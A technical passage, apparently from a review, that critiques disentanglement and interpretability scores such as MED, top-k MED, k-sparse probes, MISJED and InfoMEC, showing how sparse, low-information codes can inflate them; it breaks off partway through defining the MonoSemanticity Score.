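SEPIN@k seems to be rare in recent work, even in papers that build directly on NCL. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) add a gate to NCL that switches off dimensions for features shared by many images, such as a blue sky. They use class labels to evaluate the dimensions, measuring semantic consistency (the extent to which the images that activate a dimension belong to one class) and the entropy of each dimension's activity over the classes.

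They also test selected dimensions directly by using only 256 of them to retrieve ImageNet-100 images. Of the five closest images, 13.1% belong to the right class with their method and 12.6% with NCL. They omit the ordinary model from this test because, they say, selecting its dimensions would be meaningless. That is reasonable for its original axes, but the rotated version would again have been an informative baseline.

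*Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) applies a contrastive loss to the non-negative codes of sparse autoencoders. It treats this loss as a variant of NCL's and cites the uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that the features are disentangled. As evidence, it reports fewer dead dimensions than in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This shows that the network uses more of its code, but an active dimension can still mix several factors.

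## Keeping only the k best dimensions for each labelled factor

SEPIN@k ranks all the dimensions of a code once, by unique information. With factor labels, an evaluator can instead keep the k best dimensions for each factor. Top-k MED selects dimensions by purity, the extent to which a dimension's information concerns a single factor, while a k-sparse probe selects them by how well they predict the factor. The two selections can differ because a pure dimension may carry almost no information, and a dimension that predicts the factor well may also encode other factors.

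### Why older scores disagree on long codes

Cao and colleagues introduced MED in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* to score networks such as BYOL. BYOL learns by predicting the code of one altered version of an image from another version, without comparing the image with other images. Methods of this kind usually need about 1,000 dimensions, while VAEs in disentanglement benchmarks tend to have 10. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the choice of score determined which kind of network looked better (values multiplied by 100):

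| Score | Best VAE, 10 dimensions | BYOL, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| MIG | 25.5 | 3.3 |
| SAP | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| MED | 25.9 | 7.7 |

The FactorVAE score measures how reliably a factor can be identified from the dimension that varies least when that factor is held fixed. A longer code is more likely to contain a suitable dimension by luck, and on dSprites even an untrained 1,000-dimension network outscored one of the trained VAEs. Cao and colleagues computed DCI with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The trees rely on few dimensions per factor, so the importance matrix is much sparser than the mutual information matrix. A mixed dimension can also look pure because the trees used it for only one factor.

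Cao and colleagues argue that MIG and SAP instead underestimate disentanglement, because the best of 1,000 dimensions rarely has a large lead over the runner-up. That is plausible, but the low values in the table are poor evidence for it. Before computing MIG and SAP, the researchers used PCA to reduce BYOL's codes to 10 dimensions, the same number as the VAEs. PCA also rotates the code onto new axes, so these two values don't describe BYOL's original dimensions.

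A simpler argument for MED is its speed. For a BYOL network with 1,000 dimensions, trained on the car images of Cars3D, DCI took more than 14 hours and MED less than 20 seconds on the same machine. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) also criticizes tree-based DCI because its running time and sensitivity to settings such as tree depth increase as codes grow. It proposes InfoMEC, another set of scores based on mutual information, to measure modularity, explicitness and compactness.

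### How MED and top-k MED work

MED starts from the mutual information between each dimension zᵢ and each factor vⱼ, estimated with 20 bins per dimension. It divides every entry by the total of its column:

Rᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; vⱼ) / Σ_d I(z_d; vⱼ)

The remaining steps follow DCI disentanglement. Each dimension's purity Sᵢ is DCI's dᵢ computed from this matrix, and MED is the weighted mean of these purities.

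MED therefore measures only modularity. If 500 dimensions copy one factor and another 500 copy a second, MIG is 0 but MED is 1. This is an advantage only if the user doesn't mind the copies.

Top-k MED is for codes in which only some dimensions are pure. It first assigns each dimension to the factor with the largest entry in its row:

Gⱼ = {i : Rᵢⱼ is the largest entry in row i}

Top-k MED ranks the dimensions in each group Gⱼ by purity Sᵢ and keeps the k highest. It then combines the selected dimensions from all groups into a shorter code and computes MED for that code. With K factors, the code has at most k × K dimensions. It has fewer if any group contains fewer than k dimensions, and a factor that is not the strongest for any dimension gets none.

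One of Cao and colleagues' constructed examples shows why it helps to keep only the best dimensions. There are two independent yes-or-no factors. The first dimension holds one factor, the second holds the other, and the rest hold their average. The average is equally informative about both factors, with half a bit about each, so its purity is 0. MED for D dimensions is therefore 2/D, which is 0.67 for 3 dimensions and 0.002 for 1,000. Top-1 MED keeps only the two pure dimensions, so it is 1 for any D.

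They report scores of 0.77 and 0.31 for this example and cite them as evidence that MED is robust to the length of the code. But they used natural logarithms, which give an evenly mixed dimension a purity of 1 − ln 2 = 0.31. With logarithms to base K, as in the DCI calculation that MED is supposed to follow, MED falls almost to 0. The fall is reasonable, since nearly every dimension of the longer code is mixed, but it means MED also depends heavily on what the extra dimensions contain.

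### Results with top-k MED

Cao and colleagues compared VAEs with BYOL and with SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL. For plain MED, the VAEs had 10 latents on the four synthetic or staged data sets and 128 on CelebA. For top-k MED, every model had 1,000 dimensions, and k was 3 for Cars3D and CelebA and 2 for the others. The values are multiplied by 100:

| Score and model | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
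|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED, beta-VAE | 32.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| MED, FactorVAE | 32.5 | 55.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 0.6 |
| MED, SimSiam | 26.5 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| MED, BYOL | 31.3 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Top-k MED, beta-VAE | 16.6 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| Top-k MED, FactorVAE | 3.2 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Top-k MED, SimSiam | 39.1 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 7.2 |
| Top-k MED, BYOL | 53.7 | 19.7 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 6.8 |

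BYOL and SimSiam score far below the VAEs on Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB when all dimensions are counted, but they beat the beta-VAE with 1,000 latents on every data set once only the k best are kept. Cao and colleagues conclude that these networks contain a well-disentangled subset of dimensions that is usually at least as good as a VAE trained with few latents. Shapes3D is an exception, where SimSiam's best dimensions score 30.0 and FactorVAE scores 55.9 over all its dimensions.

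The comparison with small VAEs also favours the long codes, because selection discards about 99% of their dimensions on the synthetic images while the VAEs keep all 10 of theirs. Applying the same selection to the small VAEs would have shown how much of the difference comes from selection. Testing VAEs with 1,000 latents doesn't show this, because they train badly at that size. One collapsed until Cao and colleagues lowered its β.

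Cao and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the pure subset. They took the 10 dimensions that top-2 selection keeps from BYOL on dSprites and encoded images that differed in only one factor. Changing the horizontal position, the vertical position or the scale strongly affected only one or two of the 10. Changing the orientation affected several, partly because of the data set, in which a square looks the same after half a turn.

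The subset also loses a lot of information. The next table shows how accurately a linear classifier (logistic regression) predicted the factors, averaged over the factors of each data set:

| Code | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, all 1,000 dimensions | 54.6% | 71.5% | 81.2% | 57.2% | 81.9% |
| BYOL, top-k dimensions | 37.9% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 40.2% | 81.9% |
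| Beta-VAE, all latents | 34.5% | 35.6% | 65.0% | 48.6% | 82.1% |

On Cars3D, BYOL's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points while its score rose from 9.7 to 31.8. The unchanged accuracy on CelebA isn't very reassuring, because many of its 40 yes-or-no attributes are rare and a classifier can do well by always giving the more common answer.

DCI moved in the opposite direction to MED. For BYOL on Cars3D, it fell from 48.5 to 15.8 after the selection, which Cao and colleagues attribute to "massive information loss". Only 9 dimensions remain to identify 183 types of car, and only 3 of those dimensions mainly encode the type. DCI's trees therefore also use the elevation dimensions to predict type, so those dimensions appear to encode both factors. MED has no classifier that could fail in this way, so its score does not reflect the loss.

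*DisDiff* (2023), which separates factors in an image-generating diffusion model, copies the published Shapes3D results into a table that lists the beta-VAE with a MED of 52.5 and a top-k MED of 19.2. The first value comes from a network with 10 latents and the second from one with 1,000. A reader who assumed both came from the same network would wrongly conclude that keeping the purest dimensions made the beta-VAE's code less pure.

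### Ranking by purity or by information

The matrix of dimensions A to D from the section on labelled scores shows why selecting by purity is risky. A mostly captures colour (0.90 bits), B mostly captures size, C mixes the two, and D has only 0.01 bits, all about colour. For colour, top-1 selection by purity picks D, with a purity of 1, over A, with a purity of about 0.70. For size, it picks B.

The selected code has lost nearly all its information about colour. If a dimension makes errors equally often in both directions, 0.90 bits about an evenly split factor corresponds to an accuracy of 98.7%, and 0.01 bits to 56%. The effect on the score depends on how the evaluator normalises the matrix:

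| Matrix used for the score | Keeping A and B | Keeping D and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in bits | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Columns normalised over all four dimensions | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Columns normalised again after selection | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The first two scores barely change when colour is lost, because D's weight is so small that the score is almost entirely B's purity. The bottom row follows the definition of top-k MED literally, treating the selected dimensions as a new code and renormalising their columns. B and D together have 0.06 bits about colour, of which 0.05 are in B. After renormalisation, B therefore has 83% of the colour column and 100% of the size column, so it looks almost evenly mixed.

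The drop to 0.09 is a useful warning, but not a reliable one. If B had no information about colour, D would have the whole colour column, B would have the whole size column, and the score would be a perfect 1. Normalising the columns gives every factor the same total weight, however little information the code contains about it.

It is also unclear which version the published scores use. The calculation in the study's main text divides by the column totals, but the appendix describes it as DCI's calculation with mutual information in place of importances and doesn't mention the division. Anyone who reuses the score needs to check which version the code uses and report it.

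Normalising the columns does have one clear benefit. Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample are too high on average, and more so for factors with many values. For a dimension that is independent of the factor, the average estimate in bits is approximately

(b − 1)(v − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where b is the number of bins, v the number of factor values and N the number of images. With 20 equally filled bins and 10,000 images, a pure noise dimension on Cars3D would appear to have about 0.25 bits about the type of car (183 values), 0.03 about its azimuth (24 values) and 0.004 about its elevation (4 values). Without column normalisation, its purity would be about 0.62. If most dimensions are noise, normalisation brings this close to 0, because each noise dimension then has a similarly small share of every column.

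An alternative is to rank the dimensions by their information about the factor. Top-1 selection then keeps A for colour and B for size, and the score is 0.69 in all three versions. Top-2 selection adds C, the next most informative dimension, for both factors. C is mixed, so the score correctly falls to 0.48. But ranking by information can exclude good pure dimensions. If one dimension holds c + 2s, which gives 1 bit about each factor, top-1 selection would keep it for both factors, even if another dimension held 0.95 bits about colour alone and a third held 0.95 bits about size alone.

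A sensible compromise is to rank by purity only the dimensions that carry a minimum amount of information about the factor. If that minimum is half of what the factor's most informative dimension carries, D is excluded and A is selected to represent colour. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix it before looking at the scores and report how much information the selected dimensions carry about each factor.

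The k best dimensions also need to be chosen on one set of images and scored on another. The highest purity among hundreds of weak dimensions is partly luck, since small estimation errors can make a useless dimension appear to concern a single factor. The same dimension would usually look mixed on new images, so scoring it there removes this advantage. The published procedure for top-k MED doesn't include such a split. Cao and colleagues found that the ranking of models on dSprites was the same for k = 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100, but this doesn't rule out a bias that favours the same models at every k.

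### How a k-sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k dimensions of those activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes to test for more than 100 properties in the neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

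Finding the best k of many thousands of neurons is hard because there are so many possible combinations. The usual shortcut is to score each neuron separately and keep the k highest. The score can be the difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs with the property and on inputs without it, or the mutual information between its activation and the label. Another approach is to train a probe on all the neurons with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, then keep the neurons with the largest weights.

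Gurnee and colleagues add two methods that consider neurons jointly. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing finds the provably best combination but is practical only for small k. To save time, both start from a shortlist of neurons with large differences in average activation.

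Whatever the criterion, the evaluator then trains a new logistic regression probe on the selected neurons alone and tests it on held-out data. Gurnee and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives it correctly identifies).

The dimensions that the probe keeps must be informative, so it would choose A over D, but they need not be pure. A 1-sparse probe for size is 100% accurate on the dimension c + 2s, which also stores colour, because every large shape has a value of 2 or more. Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95 on the probing data, but across a larger body of text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too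 rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

### Reading accuracy against k

Rotating a code doesn't change how well a probe on all the dimensions can do, but it can change the accuracy of a k-sparse probe. Suppose that a 16-dimensional code has one dimension that averages 2 when a property is present and −2 when it is absent, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other 15 dimensions contain only noise. A suitable rotation spreads the signal evenly, so that each dimension averages 0.5 or −0.5 with the same amount of noise. If half the inputs have the property, the best possible accuracy is:

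| Dimensions allowed | Signal in one dimension | Signal spread over 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The two codes differ in the accuracy of the 1-sparse probe but not in that of the full probe. The useful result is therefore the whole curve of accuracy against k, with the full probe's accuracy as a reference. If accuracy at k = 1 is close to the full probe's, a single dimension is enough to detect the property. If accuracy rises slowly with k, the information is spread across dimensions.

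One possible cause of a slow rise is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by representing each with a combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for compound words such as "social security" in the early layers of the Pythia models also respond to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested.

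The same curve can arise without superposition. A network might have one neuron that responds only to football players and another that responds only to basketball players, and a probe for "athlete" would need both. Checking which neurons are active together can identify this case, because only one of the two responds to any given athlete. This check does not help with a property such as "living female footballer" if the network combines separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. In that case, low accuracy at k = 1 may mean that the label is more complicated than the network's categories.

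Precision and recall can help find such mismatches. A neuron with high recall but low precision may represent something broader than the label, and one with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower. Redundancy is harder to notice. If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one, so finding all the relevant neurons requires removing the selected ones and repeating the search.

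### Probes on sparse autoencoders

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training data. On held-out data they measured AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

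Probes with more latents did better on average, so Kantamneni and colleagues used 128 latents for performance and 16 for interpretability. Probes on the original activations were still better on average. They also warn against training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test result, because that uses the test data to choose the probe. They chose between methods on validation data instead. They selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks this way, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test result.

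Latents selected on training data can still reflect misleading correlations in that data. For a task on recognising the phrase "living room", the top eight latents included one for living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank the eight by relevance. On text from a different distribution, AUC was 0.024 higher with only the most relevant latent than with all eight, because the other seven had helped the probe fit the training data but not recognise the phrase.

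A code can also preserve information for probes that use every dimension without concentrating it in a few. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) added a training term to keep linear models' predictions the same whether they use the original activations or the SAE's reconstruction. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the differences in prediction by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening the reconstruction. In a test on a Pythia model, however, probes limited to a few latents did no better than with an ordinary SAE.

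Sparse probing remains a common test of SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) probes the best one or five latents on six image data sets and the same 113 language tasks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) probes 1, 20 and 100 latents, ranked by the mutual information between the class and whether the latent is active. It excludes constant latents, removes test texts that also appear in the training data and reports results for probes on the full activations for comparison.

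The ranking method may matter little when one latent clearly matches the concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. A 1-sparse probe gave nearly the same results as choosing the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to a full probe. But high accuracy at k = 1 doesn't prove that training produced a meaningful latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

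### Four concepts at once

Most probing experiments examine one concept at a time, so they can't show whether a latent also responds to others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and could control how often two concept values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together.

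Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B: the standard ReLU SAE, the TopK SAE, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). SpADE bases a latent's activity on the distance between the activations and a learned point. The SSAE encodes the difference between the activations of two sentences. They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

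The first test measured the average correlation, on the test sentences, between each concept value and the latent that correlated best with it. Ordinary supervised probes did much better than any SAE until the correlation between the two concept values in the training data reached about 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best of the unsupervised methods, and the SSAEs' scores held up even when the two values always occurred together.

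Mueller and colleagues estimated how many latents it takes to predict each concept by measuring the correlation between a k-sparse probe's output and the label as k increased. For TopK SAEs, SpADE, SSAEs and the public SAEs, the correlation levelled off at around 10 latents, at a value close to that of a probe on all the original activations. For the ReLU SAEs, it was still rising at 50 latents, possibly because they weren't very sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, about half of their latents were active for a given input, compared with 0.6% for the TopK SAEs.

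For the same k, probes on TopK SAEs and SSAEs also did better than probes on the original dimensions, so these SAEs concentrated the concepts. The SAE types ranked in mostly the same order at every k up to 50. The selection method mattered more. Ranking dimensions by the weights of a penalised probe worked better for small k, but ranking them by the difference in average activation generally overtook it between 5 and 10 dimensions.

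The DCI-ES scores are consistent with this. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most latents respond to only one concept, while each concept is spread over many latents. The k-sparse probes independently support the claim that concepts are spread out. The claim that most latents respond to only one concept rests on DCI disentanglement, which can be too high for codes with many more dimensions than factors. Joshi and colleagues tested three scores on such codes and found none that was reliable for all kinds of encoder. The SAEs got higher disentanglement scores than the original activations, but they also have far more dimensions, which may explain part of the difference.

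Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the best latent for a concept could control it. They set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data, passed the changed activations through the rest of the model and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the intended concept value divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own latent with the summed effects of the other concepts' latents on it. Both can exceed 1. The averages for nearly uncorrelated training data (a correlation of 0.1) were:

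| SAE | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

These ratios look worse than they are because the denominator adds up many effects. For a sentiment latent, it sums the effects on all eight values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 0.84 therefore means that the average effect on an unrelated value is about 15% of the intended effect, and 0.29 means about 43%. The interference is still substantial, especially for latents that seemed to respond to a single concept. Some of it may come from intervening at five times the maximum, which is far outside the latent's normal range.

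Because completeness was low, Mueller and colleagues thought that changing one latent might have too little effect on its own concept. They did not expect it to affect other concepts, but each latent affected several. When they changed two latents at once, the latents did not interfere with each other. The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98.

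This may be because the latents that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

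## How a sparse code with little information earns a high score

A code can score better because it has lost information. A dimension that responds to very few inputs is less likely to respond to the wrong ones, and a factor that is missing from the code can't be mixed with the others. Most disentanglement scores reward at least one kind of loss, though not always the same one.

### Purity of rarely active dimensions

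Wang and colleagues report class consistency to show that NCL's features are interpretable. For each dimension, they take the test images that activate it and compute the share that belongs to the most common class among them. They leave out dimensions that are zero on every test image.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in 100 equally common classes, and a dimension is active on just one image. Its class consistency is 100%, and it would be 100% whichever image that was. The entropy of such a dimension is

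H = −0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

and no dimension can carry more information than its entropy. Naming the class takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, of which this dimension supplies about 0.0007.

Many such dimensions together are not much better. If a code has 2,048 of them, each active on a different image, the mean class consistency is still 100%, but the other 7,952 images share the same all-zero code. A classifier that correctly names the class of those 2,048 images and guesses for the rest is right about 21% of the time.

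The consistency that a dimension reaches by chance also depends on how often it is active. If a dimension is active on randomly chosen images, its consistency is 100% with one image, about 50% with two and about 2% with 1,000.

Trained SAEs show a similar effect. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the output of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They computed class consistency, which they call binary purity, on the ImageNet validation set. It has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so a latent that is active on n images can't have a purity above 50/n once n exceeds 50. The table shows this limit for a latent with the average level of activity:

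| k | Images per latent, on average | Purity limit at that average | Measured purity | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 195 | 26% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 391 | 13% | 15% | 0.82 |
| 128 | 781 | 6% | 10% | 0.87 |

The measured purity can exceed the limit because many latents are active less often than average. Increasing k from 32 to 128 halves the purity but cuts the limit by three quarters, so the drop is weak evidence that the latents became less selective. The code also preserves more of the original activations as k increases over this range.

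Jacquier and colleagues' main comparison largely avoids this problem because it holds k fixed. They add a penalty on activations that the TopK step would discard. At k = 32, the penalty raises purity from 22% to 28% and leaves R² almost unchanged. The average latent is active as often as before, but mean purity could still rise if activity became less evenly distributed among the latents.

The simplest remedy is to also report recall, the share of the class's images on which the dimension is active. The dimension that is active on one image has a recall of 1% and an F1 score of only 0.02. Weighting each dimension by its activity is less reliable, because it would not help with the 2,048 dimensions above, which are all equally inactive.

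Silent dimensions have no most common class, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the mean, but doing so creates another way to raise the score. If half of a code's dimensions have a consistency of 90% and the other half 30%, the mean is 60%. If training silences the worse half, the mean rises to 90% even though no dimension has improved. The share of silent dimensions can differ widely between networks. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that identical settings left almost no latents dead on the language model GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. A mean over live latents would cover nearly the whole code for GPT-2 but only 28% of it for AlphaFold3.

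### Dividing by a dimension's own entropy

Evaluators often divide information by entropy to get a score between 0 and 1. If they use the entropy of the dimension itself, they can lift a nearly constant dimension to the top of the ranking. The table compares two dimensions with two possible values each:

| Dimension | Information about the image | Own entropy | Information ÷ own entropy | Information ÷ log₂ 2 |
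|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, wrong one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Active on one image in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.0015 bits | 1 | 0.0015 |

The problem is worst for encoders that always give the same image the same code, such as SAEs and contrastive networks. For these, a dimension's information about the image equals its entropy, so the ratio is 1 for every dimension that isn't silent.

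Do and Tran warn that this division can rank a less informative dimension above a more informative one, and they recommend dividing by the logarithm of the number of bins instead. That number is the same for every dimension, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. However, they still divide by the dimension's own entropy when they normalise unique information. If a code's dimensions were independent and each were active on one image in 10,000, its normalised SEPIN@k would be perfect, although the unnormalised value would be 0.0015 bits.

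### Independence measures that noise satisfies best

A common way to test whether two dimensions are separate is to measure their mutual information, with 0 as the ideal. Do and Tran point out that two noisy dimensions score best on this test. A pair with one noisy and one informative dimension comes next, and two informative dimensions come last because they usually overlap a little.

Their correction is called MISJED (mutual information sums joint entropy difference). It uses the sampled values zᵢ and zⱼ along with z̄ᵢ and z̄ⱼ, the means of the encoder's distributions for each image:

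MISJED = H(zᵢ) + H(zⱼ) − H(z̄ᵢ, z̄ⱼ)

This equals the mutual information of the two dimensions plus the entropy that sampling adds to the pair. If a dimension is pure noise, its mean is the same for every image and contributes nothing to the last term, so the dimension's whole entropy counts against it. For dimensions that hold fair bits, the values are:

| Pair of dimensions | Mutual information | MISJED |
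|---|---|---|
| Colour and size | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and a copy of it | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and a coin toss | 0 | 1 |
| Two coin tosses | 0 | 2 |

On CelebA, the FactorVAE's two most informative latents had a MISJED of 0.008, while its two least informative ones had a MISJED of 4.86. The AAE, which has no noisy latents, had a MISJED of about 0.02 for all the pairs that Do and Tran list.

The correction works for noisy dimensions but not for silent ones. Two silent dimensions have no entropy, so their MISJED is 0, the best possible score. More generally, if the encoder always gives the same image the same code, the sampled values equal the means, and MISJED equals the mutual information. For two dimensions that are each active on one image in 10,000, the mutual information can't exceed 0.0015 bits. A sparse code can therefore look almost perfectly independent by either measure, however little information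 it contains.

Sparsity can also make a code more orthogonal. Wang and colleagues compare 20 randomly chosen dimensions of each code and find that NCL's are closer to orthogonal than those of ordinary contrastive learning. But if two dimensions are independently 1 on a share p of images and 0 on the rest, their cosine similarity is p, so it falls from 0.1 when each is active on a tenth of the images to 0.0001 when each is active on one in 10,000. Some of NCL's orthogonality may therefore come from its sparsity alone, which is why papers should report how informative each dimension is alongside any measure of independence.

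### Strong regularisation

Regularisation that removes information from the whole code can raise purity because the weakest links tend to disappear before the strong ones. Take dimensions A, B and C from the section on labelled scores. A has 0.90 bits about colour and 0.05 about size, B has 0.05 and 0.80, and C has 0.40 about each. Suppose that stronger regularisation removes 0.40 bits from every entry, or all of it where there is less. A is left with 0.50 bits about colour, B with 0.40 bits about size, and C with nothing:

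| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted purity | 0.48 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 1 |
| MIG | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy for colour from A | 98.7% | 89% |
| Accuracy for size from B | 96.9% | 85% |

The accuracies assume that errors are equally common in both directions. Modularity and compactness are now perfect, and MIG hasn't changed because the best and second-best entries in each column fell by the same amount. If regularisation instead divided every entry by ten, purity and completeness would stay the same and MIG would drop to 0.045.

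Do and Tran observed this kind of failure on dSprites. They computed DCI with a lasso for FactorVAEs and beta-VAEs, leaving out shape because the method doesn't handle categories. Disentanglement and completeness both favoured beta-VAEs with a high β, even though the lasso predicted the factors less accurately from their codes than from the FactorVAEs' codes. The two scores also disagreed on a pair of models, one with β = 20 that had lower disentanglement but higher completeness than one with β = 50. Of DCI's three parts, only informativeness seemed to agree with RMIG and JEMMIG.

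The lasso's error alone could exaggerate the loss of information, because a lasso misses information encoded nonlinearly. But the total information about the image also fell as β rose, so the high-β beta-VAEs had really lost information.

They also suggest that DCI's weights protect the score from noisy dimensions only if the regressor relies little on them. In their experiments, the lasso sometimes gave noisy dimensions very large weights, so those dimensions counted heavily in the average. The modularity score has a similar weakness when the evaluator computes mutual information from the encoder's means instead of sampled values. A noisy dimension's means vary only slightly, but mutual information does not depend on scale, so even tiny variations can look informative.

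A fairer comparison would use models whose codes carry similar amounts of information, or plot the score against total information for several values of β. A model has improved if it gains purity without losing information. If raising β only moves the model along the same curve, the change in score may only reflect stronger regularisation.

### Missing factors

Suppose the images have ten independent factors, each a fair bit. One code stores each factor in its own dimension, while another stores only three factors and has seven silent dimensions:

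| Score | Ten factors stored | Three factors stored |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN@3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| WSEPIN | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Weighted purity | 1 | 1 |
| SEPIN@10 | 1 bit | 0.3 bits |
| MIG | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mean accuracy over the factors | 100% | 65% |
| Total information | 10 bits | 3 bits |

The top three scores can't distinguish the codes because they exclude silent dimensions or give them no weight. Someone who first counts the shorter code's informative dimensions may even think k = 3 is justified. Top-k MED has the same problem, and because it ranks dimensions by purity alone, it also makes the selection error described earlier.

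When the factors are labelled, the remedy is to report accuracy for each one, because a mean can hide a factor that is at chance. In the example, a code that predicts all ten factors poorly could also have a mean of 65%. If the missing factors are unlabelled, only a measure that covers the whole input, such as total information or reconstruction error, can detect the loss.

### How InfoMEC treats inactive dimensions

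InfoMEC, the set of scores proposed in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, addresses some of these problems. Each entry in its relation matrix is the mutual information between a factor and a dimension, divided by the entropy of the factor rather than that of the dimension. For continuous codes, it estimates mutual information from each data point's nearest neighbours instead of binning.

Before scoring, InfoMEC removes inactive dimensions. A dimension with discrete values is inactive if it has the same value on every evaluation input. A continuous one is inactive if its range is less than one twentieth of the largest range of any dimension. InfoM, the modularity score, then takes the largest entry in each remaining row as a share of the row's total, averages these shares, and rescales the result so that K factors give a score from 0 to 1:

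InfoM = (mean share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC does the same for the columns to measure compactness.

The filter removes silent dimensions but not rarely active ones, because a single strong activation gives a dimension a wide range. Every dimension that passes the filter has equal weight. InfoM is 0.59 for A, B and C, and adding dimension D, which has only 0.01 bits about colour, would raise it to 0.69. The filter could also remove a useful dimension whose values are small compared with those of another.

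Silencing dimensions can raise InfoC too. If a perfectly modular code has 12 active dimensions, two equally informative ones for each of six factors, InfoC is 0.45. Silencing one dimension of each pair raises it to 1. A code with more active dimensions than factors can't have both InfoM and InfoC at their maximum, because if each dimension captures only one factor, at least two must capture the same one. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) therefore prioritises modularity. On Shapes3D, the quantised autoencoder for which InfoMEC was developed had an InfoM of 0.99 but an InfoC of 0.53, below the 0.62 of a competing VAE.

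Neither score reliably detects a missing factor. InfoM is a perfect 1 for the code (c, 0), which contains no information about size. The framework's third score, explicitness, measures how simply the code represents each factor, so it is needed alongside the other two.

### Coherence scores for sparse autoencoders

Some recent scores for SAE latents require no labels and ask whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. The MonoSemanticity Score comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They pass a large set of images through a separate image encoder and compute sₙₘ, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for images n and m. They also rescale the latent's activations so that its weakest response is 0 and its strongest is 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, the score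 is a weighted mean of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

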